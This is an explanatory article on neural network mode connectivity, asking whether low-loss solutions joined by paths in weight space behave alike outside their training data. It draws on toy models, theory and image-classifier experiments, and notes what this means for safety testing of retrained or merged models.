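# Do connected low-loss neural networks behave differently outside their training data?

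## Low-loss regions and what counts as different behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small image classifier has about a million weights and a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the weights until the network fits a body of examples, and many different settings of the weights fit the same examples about equally well. Since 2018 researchers have known that one can often change the weights of one trained network gradually into those of another and keep a good fit to the training data the whole way. They call this mode connectivity, where a "mode" is one well-trained setting of the weights. A separate and harder question is whether the networks along the way also behave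 alike on inputs outside the training data.

### Weights, loss and training

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training data. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, averaged over the examples. A network that gives every label equal probability has a loss of 2.3 with ten labels and 4.6 with a hundred, while a network that is confident and correct has a loss near zero.

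A training run starts from random weights. A program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out which direction to adjust each weight to lower it, makes a small adjustment, and repeats this many thousands of times. The optimiser is the rule for computing the adjustments from this information. A number called the seed fixes the random choice of starting weights and example order, so two runs that differ only in their seed end at different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run.

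A low-loss solution is a setting of the weights whose training loss is below a stated threshold. There are many because each training example puts a constraint on the weights, and a network with more weights than constraints can satisfy them all in more than one way. For example, a model might estimate a room's temperature from two thermometer readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by computing $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If both thermometers gave the same, correct reading in every training example, then every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (10, −9). More examples of the same kind would not rule out any of these pairs.

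### Curves, straight lines and barriers

A setting of $D$ weights is a point in a $D$-dimensional space. Two low-loss solutions are connected if a continuous path, which may curve, joins them and the loss stays below the threshold all along it. They are linearly connected if the loss does not rise anywhere on the straight line between them, which consists of the mixtures $(1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. A basin is a set of solutions that are linearly connected to one another.

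When a path $\theta(t)$ does run over higher ground, the barrier gives the size of the rise above the level interpolated from the two ends:

$$B = \max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L(\theta(t)) - \big((1-t)\,L(\theta_A) + t\,L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

Two solutions can be connected by a zero-loss curve even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and the result by $b$, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Every pair with $ab = 1$ then has zero loss, including (2, ½) and (½, 2). Halfway along the straight line between these two solutions is (1¼, 1¼), whose product is 1.56, so for an input of 1 there is a barrier with a squared error of 0.32. But if $a$ shrinks from 2 to ½ while $b$ grows to keep the product at 1, the loss stays at zero. Some solutions aren't connected by any zero-loss path. The pair (−1, −1) also has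 zero loss, but to reach it from (1, 1), $a$ would have to pass through zero, where the loss is 1.

A symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the output unchanged on every input, such as multiplying $a$ by some number and dividing $b$ by the same number. Real networks have many symmetries. The standard one is reordering the neurons of a layer (the units that each compute one intermediate number) and the weights that read from them to match. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) differ only by rescaling, so they behave identically everywhere, even though there is a barrier on the straight line between them. The thermometer weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no barrier between them but compute different functions. The presence or absence of a barrier therefore doesn't determine whether two networks behave the same.

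Flatness describes a single solution rather than a pair. It measures how little the loss rises when the weights move a short distance from that solution. In the thermometer model, the loss is constant along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and rises steeply across it.

### The 2018 discovery

In 2018, two groups independently found that curves of low loss can connect separately trained networks. Researchers had usually pictured such networks in separate valleys, because the straight line between two of them normally crosses very high loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, each trained network had a loss of about 0.08. The loss rose to 5.53 on the straight line between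 them, which is worse than giving every class equal probability, but never exceeded 0.098 on the curve they found.

Their procedure is short. Fix the two ends, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Put a single bend point $c$ between them, which gives a path $\phi_c(t)$ made of two straight segments or one smooth arc. Then train the bend point, and nothing else, to lower the average loss along the path:

$$\ell(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\,L(\phi_c(t))$$

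In practice, the program picks a random $t$, computes the loss of the network at that point on the path, moves $c$ slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats. A path with a low average loss could still have a narrow spike, so Garipov and colleagues then measured the loss at 121 evenly spaced points and reported the highest value.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a method from chemistry to find low-loss paths between trained networks. The method places a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained ones, moves each sideways towards lower loss, and adds more wherever the loss between neighbours is still high. For a network with a million weights on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the loss was 0.0008 at the ends of the path and 0.0046 at its highest point. They conjectured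 that all the low-loss solutions of such a network form one connected region.

Their explanation was spare capacity. Suppose a network needs two neurons, A and B, and a second solution has their roles swapped. With only these neurons, every path between the two solutions passes through wrong answers. Adding an idle neuron, C, allows the swap without raising the loss. C is first made a copy of B, and the output reads from C instead of B. B is now unused, so it can change until it matches A, and the output can then read from B instead of A. That leaves A unused, so it can change until it matches C and replace it, which makes C idle again. In their experiments, barriers did shrink as networks grew wider and deeper.

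Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) challenged both methods in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*. They found that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same seed in every run unless the user changes it, so the two networks to be connected start with identical weights and finish close together. When Tian and colleagues ran the curve procedure on two networks with different seeds, the loss along the path rose above 1.15. They also reran the chain method four times and got peak losses between 0.52 and 1.65, compared with the 0.03 reported by Draxler and colleagues.

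The point about the seed is weaker than it looks, because Garipov and colleagues state that their pairs had different starting weights and that they ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the script is written for PyTorch, a different software library. The failed reruns are stronger evidence, although Draxler and colleagues replaced bad paths with better ones found by way of other networks, and a single run doesn't include that step. The existence of the paths doesn't depend on either method, because Tian and colleagues found them with a third. Their algorithm takes a small step from one network towards the other, rescales the weights (averaging unrelated weights shrinks them), trains briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeats, working through the layers in groups. On CIFAR-10, it produced a path between two networks with essentially uncorrelated weights, and the loss stayed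 below 0.006 along the path.

### How far connectivity extends

Low-loss paths also connect networks trained with very different recipes. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained a reference image classifier and six variants, including one with a different optimiser, one with batches forty times as large and one with much more widely spread starting weights. A high-accuracy curve joined the reference to each variant, so any two variants were also connected through the reference.

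Low-loss paths also exist across different architectures and tasks. The method of Tian and colleagues worked on about a dozen image-classifier designs, including a compact transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied it to small networks that add numbers modulo 97. The loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and ten repetitions gave nearly the same result, which led to a conjecture, similar to that of Draxler and colleagues, that this task has a single connected low-loss region. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found the first such paths for a network that generates pictures of flowers and for one that matches photographs to captions. They tried one pair of seeds for each, which shows that a path can exist but not how often one does.

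For language models the evidence is recent and mostly starts with an alignment step: a program uses symmetries to rewrite the networks so that corresponding parts sit in corresponding places, which changes the weights and leaves the behaviour alone. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, did this with small GPT-2 models on five bodies of text. On straight lines between models trained with the same optimiser, barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 remained. One bend in the path cut them to between 0.01 and 0.06. (They computed the barrier on validation text, which the models had not trained on.)

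The same study found a path between models trained with two different optimisers, AdamW and Muon, which leave measurably different patterns in the weights. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the reported points along the path. The optimiser can still matter, however. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a network with two neurons in its hidden layer and proved that any path in it from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution must reach a loss of at least ½.

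Straight low-loss paths can connect larger models when alignment adjusts both networks. Li and Shen (2026) used this approach in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* and brought the loss barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million weights, though small barriers remained for models with billions. Crisostomi (2026) notes in *Model Merging* that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base are much more linearly connected than models trained from different seeds, partly because pretraining has already determined what each neuron does.

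If the conjecture of a single region is right, any two low-loss solutions of an architecture are connected, so we learn almost nothing about a particular pair by finding that it is connected. Linear connectivity without alignment is a stricter relation and could be more informative.

### Levels of difference

Two networks can have different weights but compute the same function, as they do when related by a symmetry. They can also differ in their outputs on the training data, though low loss limits how much. If two image classifiers both put nearly all their probability on the correct label for nearly every training image, their outputs can differ only slightly on most of those images. Language models can differ more because text is only partly predictable. Two models with an average loss of 3.5 can assign quite different probabilities to the next word.

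Networks can also be compared by their outputs on held-out data, meaning new examples drawn from the same source as the training data. Two networks with equal accuracy can still label many examples differently, so it matters whether one compares scores or answers. Garipov and colleagues report that separately trained networks classified about 78.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and that two such networks gave different labels on 19.97% of the images.

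Weights that all give zero training loss can disagree under distribution shift, where the inputs come from a different source than the training data. If the second thermometer fails and reads 0 in a room at 20 degrees, the weights (1, 0) give an estimate of 20, (0, 1) give 0, and (10, −9) give 200. All three had zero training loss and would also have had zero loss on any held-out data in which the thermometers agreed.

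The last level is conduct over many steps. When a language model acts as an agent, for example by running programs or sending messages, each action changes its next input, so small differences can add up. If two models have a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step, and the steps are independent, they have a 37% chance of choosing the same actions for a hundred steps. Safety evaluations test whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation or avoids harmful actions, and they often involve both many steps and distribution shift.

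### The question

Let $b$ be some measurement of behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Two solutions in the same connected low-loss region may be able to differ in $b$ much more than the solutions that training actually reaches. For example, the thermometer region contains (10, −9), but training that starts from weights near zero ends close to (½, ½).

Developers need the answer because the weights they test are often not the weights people end up using. After testing, a developer may retrain with a new seed, pick a later checkpoint, or fine-tune again. Other people may average the model with a different one. According to Crisostomi, such merged models make up roughly 30% of one public leaderboard of language models. If connected solutions behaved alike, one round of safety testing could cover all these models, and checking the loss along a path, which takes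 little compute, would show whether a new model was covered. If they don't, a passed test is evidence only about the weights tested, and each new set needs its own test.

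## What theory guarantees and what it leaves open

A zero-loss path between two solutions does not guarantee that they behave alike outside the training data. A model with only two weights proves this, because its connected solutions can disagree there without limit. There is also a two-weight model whose connected solutions cannot disagree at all. Training reaches only some of the connected solutions, and the consequences of that are harder to work out.

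### Two models with two weights

Take the thermometer model again, which computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In training, both readings equal the true temperature $y$, so the model answers $(w_1+w_2)y$ and its average squared error is

$$L(w) = (w_1+w_2-1)^2\;\overline{y^2}$$

where $\overline{y^2}$ is the average of the squared temperatures. The loss is zero exactly on the line $w_1+w_2=1$, so any two solutions are linearly connected. But on the input (1, 0), where the thermometers disagree, the answer slides steadily from 1 to 0 as the weights move along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For any two solutions $w$ and $w'$ the difference between their answers is

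$$f_w(x) - f_{w'}(x) = (w_1-w_1')(x_1-x_2)$$

The factor $x_1-x_2$ is zero on every training input and on every held-out input from the same source. On other inputs, the difference between the two solutions' outputs grows with the distance between the solutions, and it has no upper limit because the line is infinitely long. A single training example with readings (1, 0) and label 1 would rule out every solution except (1, 0).

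In the product model from the previous section, $f(x) = abx$, every solution with $ab=1$ returns $x$ for every $x$. The solutions $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both do this, although no zero-loss path connects them. Two solutions can therefore behave the same without being connected, and being connected doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Flat directions

The two models differ in whether a change of weights that preserves the training outputs also preserves the other outputs. The Jacobian, $J$, makes this checkable. It is a table with one row for each training output and one column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. If the weights move a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $v$, the training outputs change by about $\varepsilon Jv$. When $Jv=0$ the direction is flat, meaning that the training outputs stay the same to first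 order. For a new input $x^*$, let $g(x^*)$ be the row of rates that it would have in the table. Its output changes by

$$f(x^*,\theta+\varepsilon v)-f(x^*,\theta)\approx\varepsilon\,g(x^*)\cdot v$$

This is zero for every flat direction only if $g(x^*)$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $J$.

In the thermometer model, every row of $J$ is a multiple of (1, 1), so $v=(1,-1)$ is flat. The input (1, 0) has $g=(1,0)$, so $g\cdot v=1$ and its answer changes at rate 1 along $v$. In the product model, an input $x$ has $g=(bx,ax)$ and the flat direction is $v=(a,-b)$, so $g\cdot v=abx-abx=0$ for every $x$.

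Large networks have many flat directions. A network with a million weights that produces ten outputs for each of 50,000 training images has at least 500,000 independent ones. Some come from symmetries and leave the output unchanged on every input, as in the product model, while others may change the output on unfamiliar inputs, as in the thermometer model. The training loss doesn't distinguish the two kinds. The same reasoning applies to curved paths. A path that keeps the training outputs exactly constant moves in a flat direction at every point, and the small changes $g\cdot v$ on a new input add up along the path.

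In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) turned this into a test for a trained network. Their score for an input is the length of the part of $g(x^*)$ that lies in flat directions. They proved that, to first order, the score is proportional to how much the answer varies when the weights move at random along those directions. They then trained twenty networks with different seeds on each of four small data sets. The correlation across inputs between the score and the spread of the twenty answers ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. The experiment didn't test whether the networks were connected, but it is evidence that the flat directions around one network help predict how other runs will differ from it.

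When all low-loss solutions are connected, a connection between two of them is no evidence that they behave alike outside the training data. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) reviews several proofs that all low-loss solutions are connected. One, by Nguyen in 2021, covers a class of networks whose first hidden layer has at least $N+1$ neurons for $N$ training examples. In such a network, any two settings of the weights with a loss below a threshold are connected by a path that stays below it. Suppose the network can also fit one more example, whatever its label. Then for every possible label, some low-loss solution assigns that label to the example, and all these solutions lie in one connected region.

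### When fitting the data is enough

Under some conditions, almost all solutions do agree everywhere. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that with enough training examples, a randomly chosen zero-loss solution computes the true function on every input with probability 1. The number of examples needed is at most

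$$d_\Theta-d_{\bar\Theta}+1$$

where $d_\Theta$ is the number of weights and $d_{\bar\Theta}$ is the dimension of the set of weights that compute the true function. Each example removes one dimension from the set of wrong solutions that still fit. Eventually that set has a lower dimension than the set of right ones, so a random draw almost never lands in it. The product model has two weights and a one-dimensional curve of right solutions, so two examples are enough.

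The theorem assumes labels without noise, a smooth network that can represent the true function exactly, and training inputs that vary in every direction of the input space. The thermometer data fail the last condition because they all lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. Ordinary image collections fail it too. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, so the data don't constrain the weights applied to those pixels. For networks that fit the data only approximately, which is the usual case, Yoshida and colleagues have a weaker result that bounds only the average error on the training distribution.

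### How often accurate models can disagree

On a single distribution there is a guarantee for classifiers that needs none of these assumptions. If two classifiers give an input different labels, at least one of them is wrong. So if their error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$,

$$P(A\neq B)\le e_A+e_B$$

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a version of this for classifiers that perform almost as well as the best one. The proof doesn't use the models' weights, so it holds whether or not the two models are connected.

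Models can reach the bound. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points in four equal groups and four classifiers, each of which gets a different group wrong. Each classifier has an error rate of 25%, and any two disagree on 50 points. Trained networks tend to share many of their mistakes. The CIFAR-100 networks of Garipov and colleagues had error rates of about 21.5%, which would allow them to disagree on 43% of images, but they disagreed on 20%. Even so, models with similar accuracy can give very different answers. In American data on criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it about over 17% of people.

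Two models with an error rate of 2% each can disagree on at most 4% of inputs. If one kind of situation, such as a particular type of dangerous request, makes up 0.01% of inputs, the models could disagree on every instance of it, and those disagreements would be only 1/400 of the 4% allowed. In general, if a situation has a share $p$ of the inputs, the bound on disagreement within it is $(e_A+e_B)/p$, which is useless once it reaches 1. To guarantee disagreement on less than 10% of these requests, the two error rates would have to add up to less than 0.001%. If the situation never occurs in the distribution, even error rates of zero don't limit how often the models disagree on it.

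Language models have the same gap, with loss in place of the error rate. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave the models openings that break this pattern, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of each letter. On average over twenty seeds, 43.7% did. Two further models, one given extra training towards equal numbers and the other against them, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates.

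Openings like "abaa" have zero probability in the training distribution, whereas almost anything can occur in real text. Reizinger and colleagues proved, for an idealised kind of text, that low loss doesn't rule out failure on prompts that are possible but very rare. A model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still fail to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

### What symmetries contribute

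Much of the connectivity in neural networks comes from symmetries, which change the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Continuous symmetries, such as the rescaling in the product model, produce curves of zero loss. Discrete symmetries, such as the reordering of neurons, take the network from one point in weight space to another without a path between them.

Zhao and colleagues worked out how the two kinds are related in networks that only multiply by square matrices, one per layer. If the training inputs span the whole input space, the zero-loss solutions of a network with $l$ layers form $2^{l-1}$ separate pieces. With two layers of one neuron each, these are the product model's two pieces, where $a$ and $b$ are both positive or both negative. The data determine the product of all the matrices, so every solution computes the same function. When each layer has at least two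 neurons, reordering neurons can bring any two solutions into the same piece. In a three-layer network with one neuron per layer, adding a connection that skips the first two layers reduces the number of pieces from four to three.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a straight line between two such solutions can still cross an arbitrarily high loss barrier. Their proof covers a broad class of networks in which scaling up one of the last two layers can be offset by scaling down the other. They also showed that the barrier must be low if a constant-loss curve with curvature at most $\kappa$ joins two solutions a distance $d$ apart, and $\kappa d$ is small. Every point on the straight line then lies within about $\kappa d^2/8$ of the constant-loss set. This result describes the shape of the low-loss region, and it holds whether or not the network's outputs on inputs outside the training data change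 along the curve.

Nearly flat paths that change a network's function can run alongside paths that come from a symmetry. If a network contains two copies of a neuron, their outgoing weights can be $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$ for any number $\gamma$, which gives a straight line of weights that all compute the same function. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports channels running alongside these lines. Along a channel, the loss falls extremely slowly while one outgoing weight goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. The function changes because the two neurons gradually come to act as a gated linear unit, in which one function of the input multiplies another. Gradient-based training of small networks often ended up in these channels, which look like ordinary flat minima unless inspected closely.

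Two models that compute the same function can diverge during fine-tuning, as Reizinger and colleagues point out. Suppose a developer retrains the product model to double its input. For an input of 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both start with an output of 1. One gradient step of size 0.001 moves the output to 1.004 for the first pair and 1.20 for the second.

### Why flatness doesn't settle it

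Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can change the flatness of a solution without changing the function it computes. This is an objection to predicting behaviour from flatness, which relies on the old and popular idea that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. In the product model with an input of 1, the largest curvature of the loss is $2(a^2+b^2)$. This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both solutions return their input unchanged.

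Dinh and colleagues proved the same for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature. They also considered another common definition of flatness, the volume of the connected low-loss region around a solution. Rescaling extends this region without limit, so its volume is infinite for every minimum and cannot be used to rank them. In the standard parametrisation, they found no way to manipulate sharpness measured along a few randomly chosen directions.

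One reply is to define flatness so that rescaling cannot affect it, as *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) proposes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes the general problem as unsolved, because rescaling individual neurons can still change the measures in use. Even with a measure that rescaling could not change, the thermometer model would remain a counterexample, because its loss has the same curvature at every solution, yet the solutions give different answers to the input (1, 0).

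### Where gradient descent ends up

The argument so far has been about which solutions exist. One could reply that training doesn't reach them all equally often, and that the ones it reaches may be much more alike. A training method has an implicit bias when it favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, even though the loss doesn't include that preference. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys attempts to characterise this bias. Known cases include biases towards small weights, sparse solutions and wide margins between classes.

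For the thermometer model we can work out the bias exactly. Both inputs are equal in every training example, so each gradient step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, and their difference never changes. A run that starts at $(s_1,s_2)$ ends at

$$w_1=\tfrac12+\tfrac{s_1-s_2}{2},\qquad w_2=\tfrac12-\tfrac{s_1-s_2}{2}$$

The model's output for the input (1, 0) is $w_1$. If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the outputs from different seeds cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Trained models therefore give similar outputs for this input, even though the low-loss region includes models with every possible output.

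The solution the runs agree on depends on choices unrelated to the task, such as the units of the inputs. Suppose the second thermometer reports tenths of a degree, so a room at 1 degree gives the readings (1, 10). The low-loss line becomes $w_1+10w_2=1$, and training from zero ends at (1/101, 10/101). If the second thermometer then fails and reads 0, the model answers about 0.01, compared with 0.5 when both thermometers report degrees. Implicit bias makes the runs consistent with each other but not necessarily correct, though the consistency is useful to a developer who has tested one of them.

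*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) has an example with three voters, who each vote +1 or −1. The model has to output the majority, but the training data never include a case where voters 1 and 2 both vote −1. For certain models, the bias is towards the function with the least weight on high-degree terms, where the degree is the number of votes multiplied together. The majority function has a term of degree three. On the training cases, this simpler function matches it exactly:

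$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

When voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, the majority is −1 but this function gives +1. So here the theory of implicit bias does predict behaviour outside the training distribution, and it predicts that every run makes the same mistake.

The step size also limits which minima gradient descent can settle at. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) explains that with a step size of $\eta$, gradient descent overshoots any minimum whose sharpness, or curvature, exceeds $2/\eta$. A step size of 0.1 puts the limit at 20, which excludes (10, 0.1) in the product model and allows (1, 1). However, those two solutions compute the same function, and in the thermometer model all solutions are equally sharp, so the limit does not affect behaviour in either model. It might in larger networks, where sharpness and function can vary together.

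### Arguments from volume

Another argument is based on the volume of solutions rather than the training method. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise well occupy far more of the low-loss region than solutions that don't, so almost any method of finding a low-loss solution would find a good one. In high dimensions, small differences in width produce large differences in volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a minimum twice as wide along each of $N$ weights has $2^N$ times the volume. Similarly, a minimum just 1% wider along each of 10,000 weights has about $10^{43}$ times the volume.

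Measuring volume by probability, usually under the distribution that supplies the starting weights, avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues describe. In the thermometer model, this gives the same result as training. If we draw weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and keep only those that satisfy $w_1+w_2=1$, the outputs for (1, 0) again centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

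For real networks the match is approximate, and researchers disagree about how good it is. The simplest test, Guess & Check, draws random weights until some fit the training data. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), it generalised about as well as gradient descent, though only on very simple tasks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that earlier results conflict and offers a partial explanation. In three architectures and two data sets, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

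These comparisons use held-out data from the training distribution. If training did sample the region in proportion to volume, the share of fresh runs that show some unusual behaviour, including under distribution shift, would equal the share of the volume that has it. Rare solutions would still appear occasionally. A developer who fine-tunes a model or averages it with another is also no longer sampling the region this way, and could end up in a part of it that fresh runs almost never reach.

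Formal guarantees based on such preferences have a similar limit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is enough to explain why networks generalise, and supports this with a long-standing bound. Let $P(h)$ be the probability assigned to a solution $h$ before seeing any data. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

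$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R(h)$ is the error rate on $n$ training examples and $R(h)$ is the expected error rate on new ones. Simple solutions get a high $P(h)$ and so a tight bound. A model that can be compressed to about 100,000 bits and was trained on ten million examples has an expected error rate at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. But $R(h)$ is an average over the distribution that produced the training data. Two models that both satisfy the bound seldom disagree on that distribution, and the bound does not constrain their behaviour elsewhere.

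### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the volume argument exact for Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability, called the posterior, to each setting $w$ of the weights rather than choosing one setting. The posterior is proportional to the probability of $w$ before seeing the data, multiplied by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ examples.

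*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) sets out the central quantity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a solution, the volume of weights with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$. The coefficient is $D/2$ if the data determine all $D$ weights, and lower if many directions are flat. In both two-weight models, the low-loss set is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is ½ instead of 1.

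The posterior probability of the region around a solution $w^*$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

$$F\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

If two regions have equal losses, the one with the lower $\lambda$ is more probable. With a difference of ½ in $\lambda$ and a million examples, the odds are about a thousand to one. A region with a slightly higher loss can also be more probable when there are few enough examples, as *You Are What You Eat* (2025) stresses in applying the theory to AI alignment. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.001 and its $\lambda$ is lower by 2. At 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 1 to its $F$ and the lower $\lambda$ subtracts 14, so it is much more probable. At 100,000 examples, the loss adds 100 and the lower $\lambda$ subtracts only 23, so it is much less probable.

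The learning coefficient depends only on the loss over the training distribution, so it can't distinguish between solutions like those in the thermometer example, which differ only outside that distribution. Those solutions all have $\lambda=½$, so which one is favored depends on the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. The theory's usual assumptions also concern only the training distribution. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that one of them forces all optimal weights to give the same predictions, but only on data that the true distribution can produce.

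The theory is more informative when two solutions reach the same loss by different algorithms, because their learning coefficients can then differ. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so they give different answers to a string such as "())(". Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the learning coefficient of each algorithm, then changed the mix of examples to raise the coefficient of the algorithm they didn't want. When they retrained, the share of models that used each algorithm shifted as predicted.

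In this case, a quantity computed on the training distribution helped to predict behaviour outside it. The prediction works only if ordinary training favours the same solutions as the posterior. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some support but no proof. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians the underlying question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

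## Held-out accuracy and robustness along low-loss paths

Theory allows connected solutions to differ, but only experiments can show how much they do. In the most direct experiments, researchers find a low-loss path between two trained networks and test networks at points along it. Nearly all the networks tested this way so far are image classifiers. It also matters which data the loss was computed on. Some researchers fit their paths to the original training data, and others to a few clean images or to deliberately altered ones. One group judged connection by test accuracy alone.

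### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Garipov and colleagues fitted their curves to the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights. Test error changed little along most of the curves. On the curve between the two 164-layer networks for CIFAR-100, it stayed between 24.2% and 26.1%. It was 24.4% at the endpoints and rose as high as 98.8% on the straight line between them.

Networks along a path with flat training loss didn't always do equally well on test data, though. Garipov and colleagues connected two wide CIFAR-10 networks, each with a test error of about 4.5%, by two different paths. Test error never passed 4.8% on the smooth curve, but it reached 10.4% on the path with one sharp bend, even though every network they tested on that path classified all the training images correctly. They also used a curve to connect two small recurrent networks that predict the next word of a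 text, and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. Along the curve, training perplexity fell from 37.5 at the ends to as low as 29.8, while test perplexity rose from 79 to as much as 84.

One can test whether equally accurate networks make the same mistakes by averaging the probabilities they give each label, which forms an ensemble. If two networks compute the same function, the ensemble computes it too and has the same error. An ensemble with lower error than its members therefore means the networks compute different functions.

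Garipov and colleagues ensembled one end of a CIFAR-100 path with each point along it. The pair's error began to fall about a tenth of the way along, and from $t=0.4$ the pair did as well as two separately trained networks. An ensemble of 50 evenly spaced points had an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the two ends alone. An ensemble of three separately trained networks had an error of 21.01%, so adding the interior of the path helped about as much as training one more network. This makes sense because the bend point is itself a trained set of weights.

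Networks away from the path's two ends and its bend also assigned probabilities closer to 1, sometimes to the wrong label, so their test loss was higher even though their test error was almost the same. Correcting for this difference in confidence reduced the 50-point ensemble's error to 20.7%.

Symmetries can't explain these gains. Garipov and colleagues describe a path between two ReLU networks that uses only rescaling. It shrinks all the weights of one network towards zero, then grows the weights of the other from zero. The predicted labels don't change within either half of the path, so averaging a network with a shrunken copy of itself would gain nothing. The training loss rises steeply along the way, because a network with tiny weights gives every label nearly the same probability. The case that matters here is the reverse, where the labels change while the loss stays nearly the same.

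Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared predicted labels directly. They built a path between two small CIFAR-10 networks by taking points on the straight line between them and lowering the training loss from each point. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the share of predicted labels that matched those of each end network varied.

They also worked out how often two classifiers would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. With accuracies $a$ and $a'$ and $C$ classes, the share is

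$$d=a(1-a')+a'(1-a)+(1-a)(1-a')\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The first two terms cover the cases where exactly one network is right, and the last covers the cases where both are wrong but give different answers. For two networks that are each 78.5% accurate on CIFAR-100, the formula gives a disagreement rate of 38%. Garipov and colleagues' separately trained pairs disagreed 20% of the time, so even separate training produces only about half the disagreement that unrelated mistakes would.

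### One basin or several

Those paths joined networks that came from separate runs and already differed. Networks in a single basin could be much more alike, and many researchers have assumed that they are. Researchers often design ensemble methods to push the weights through high loss because they believe that only a new basin will give new predictions.

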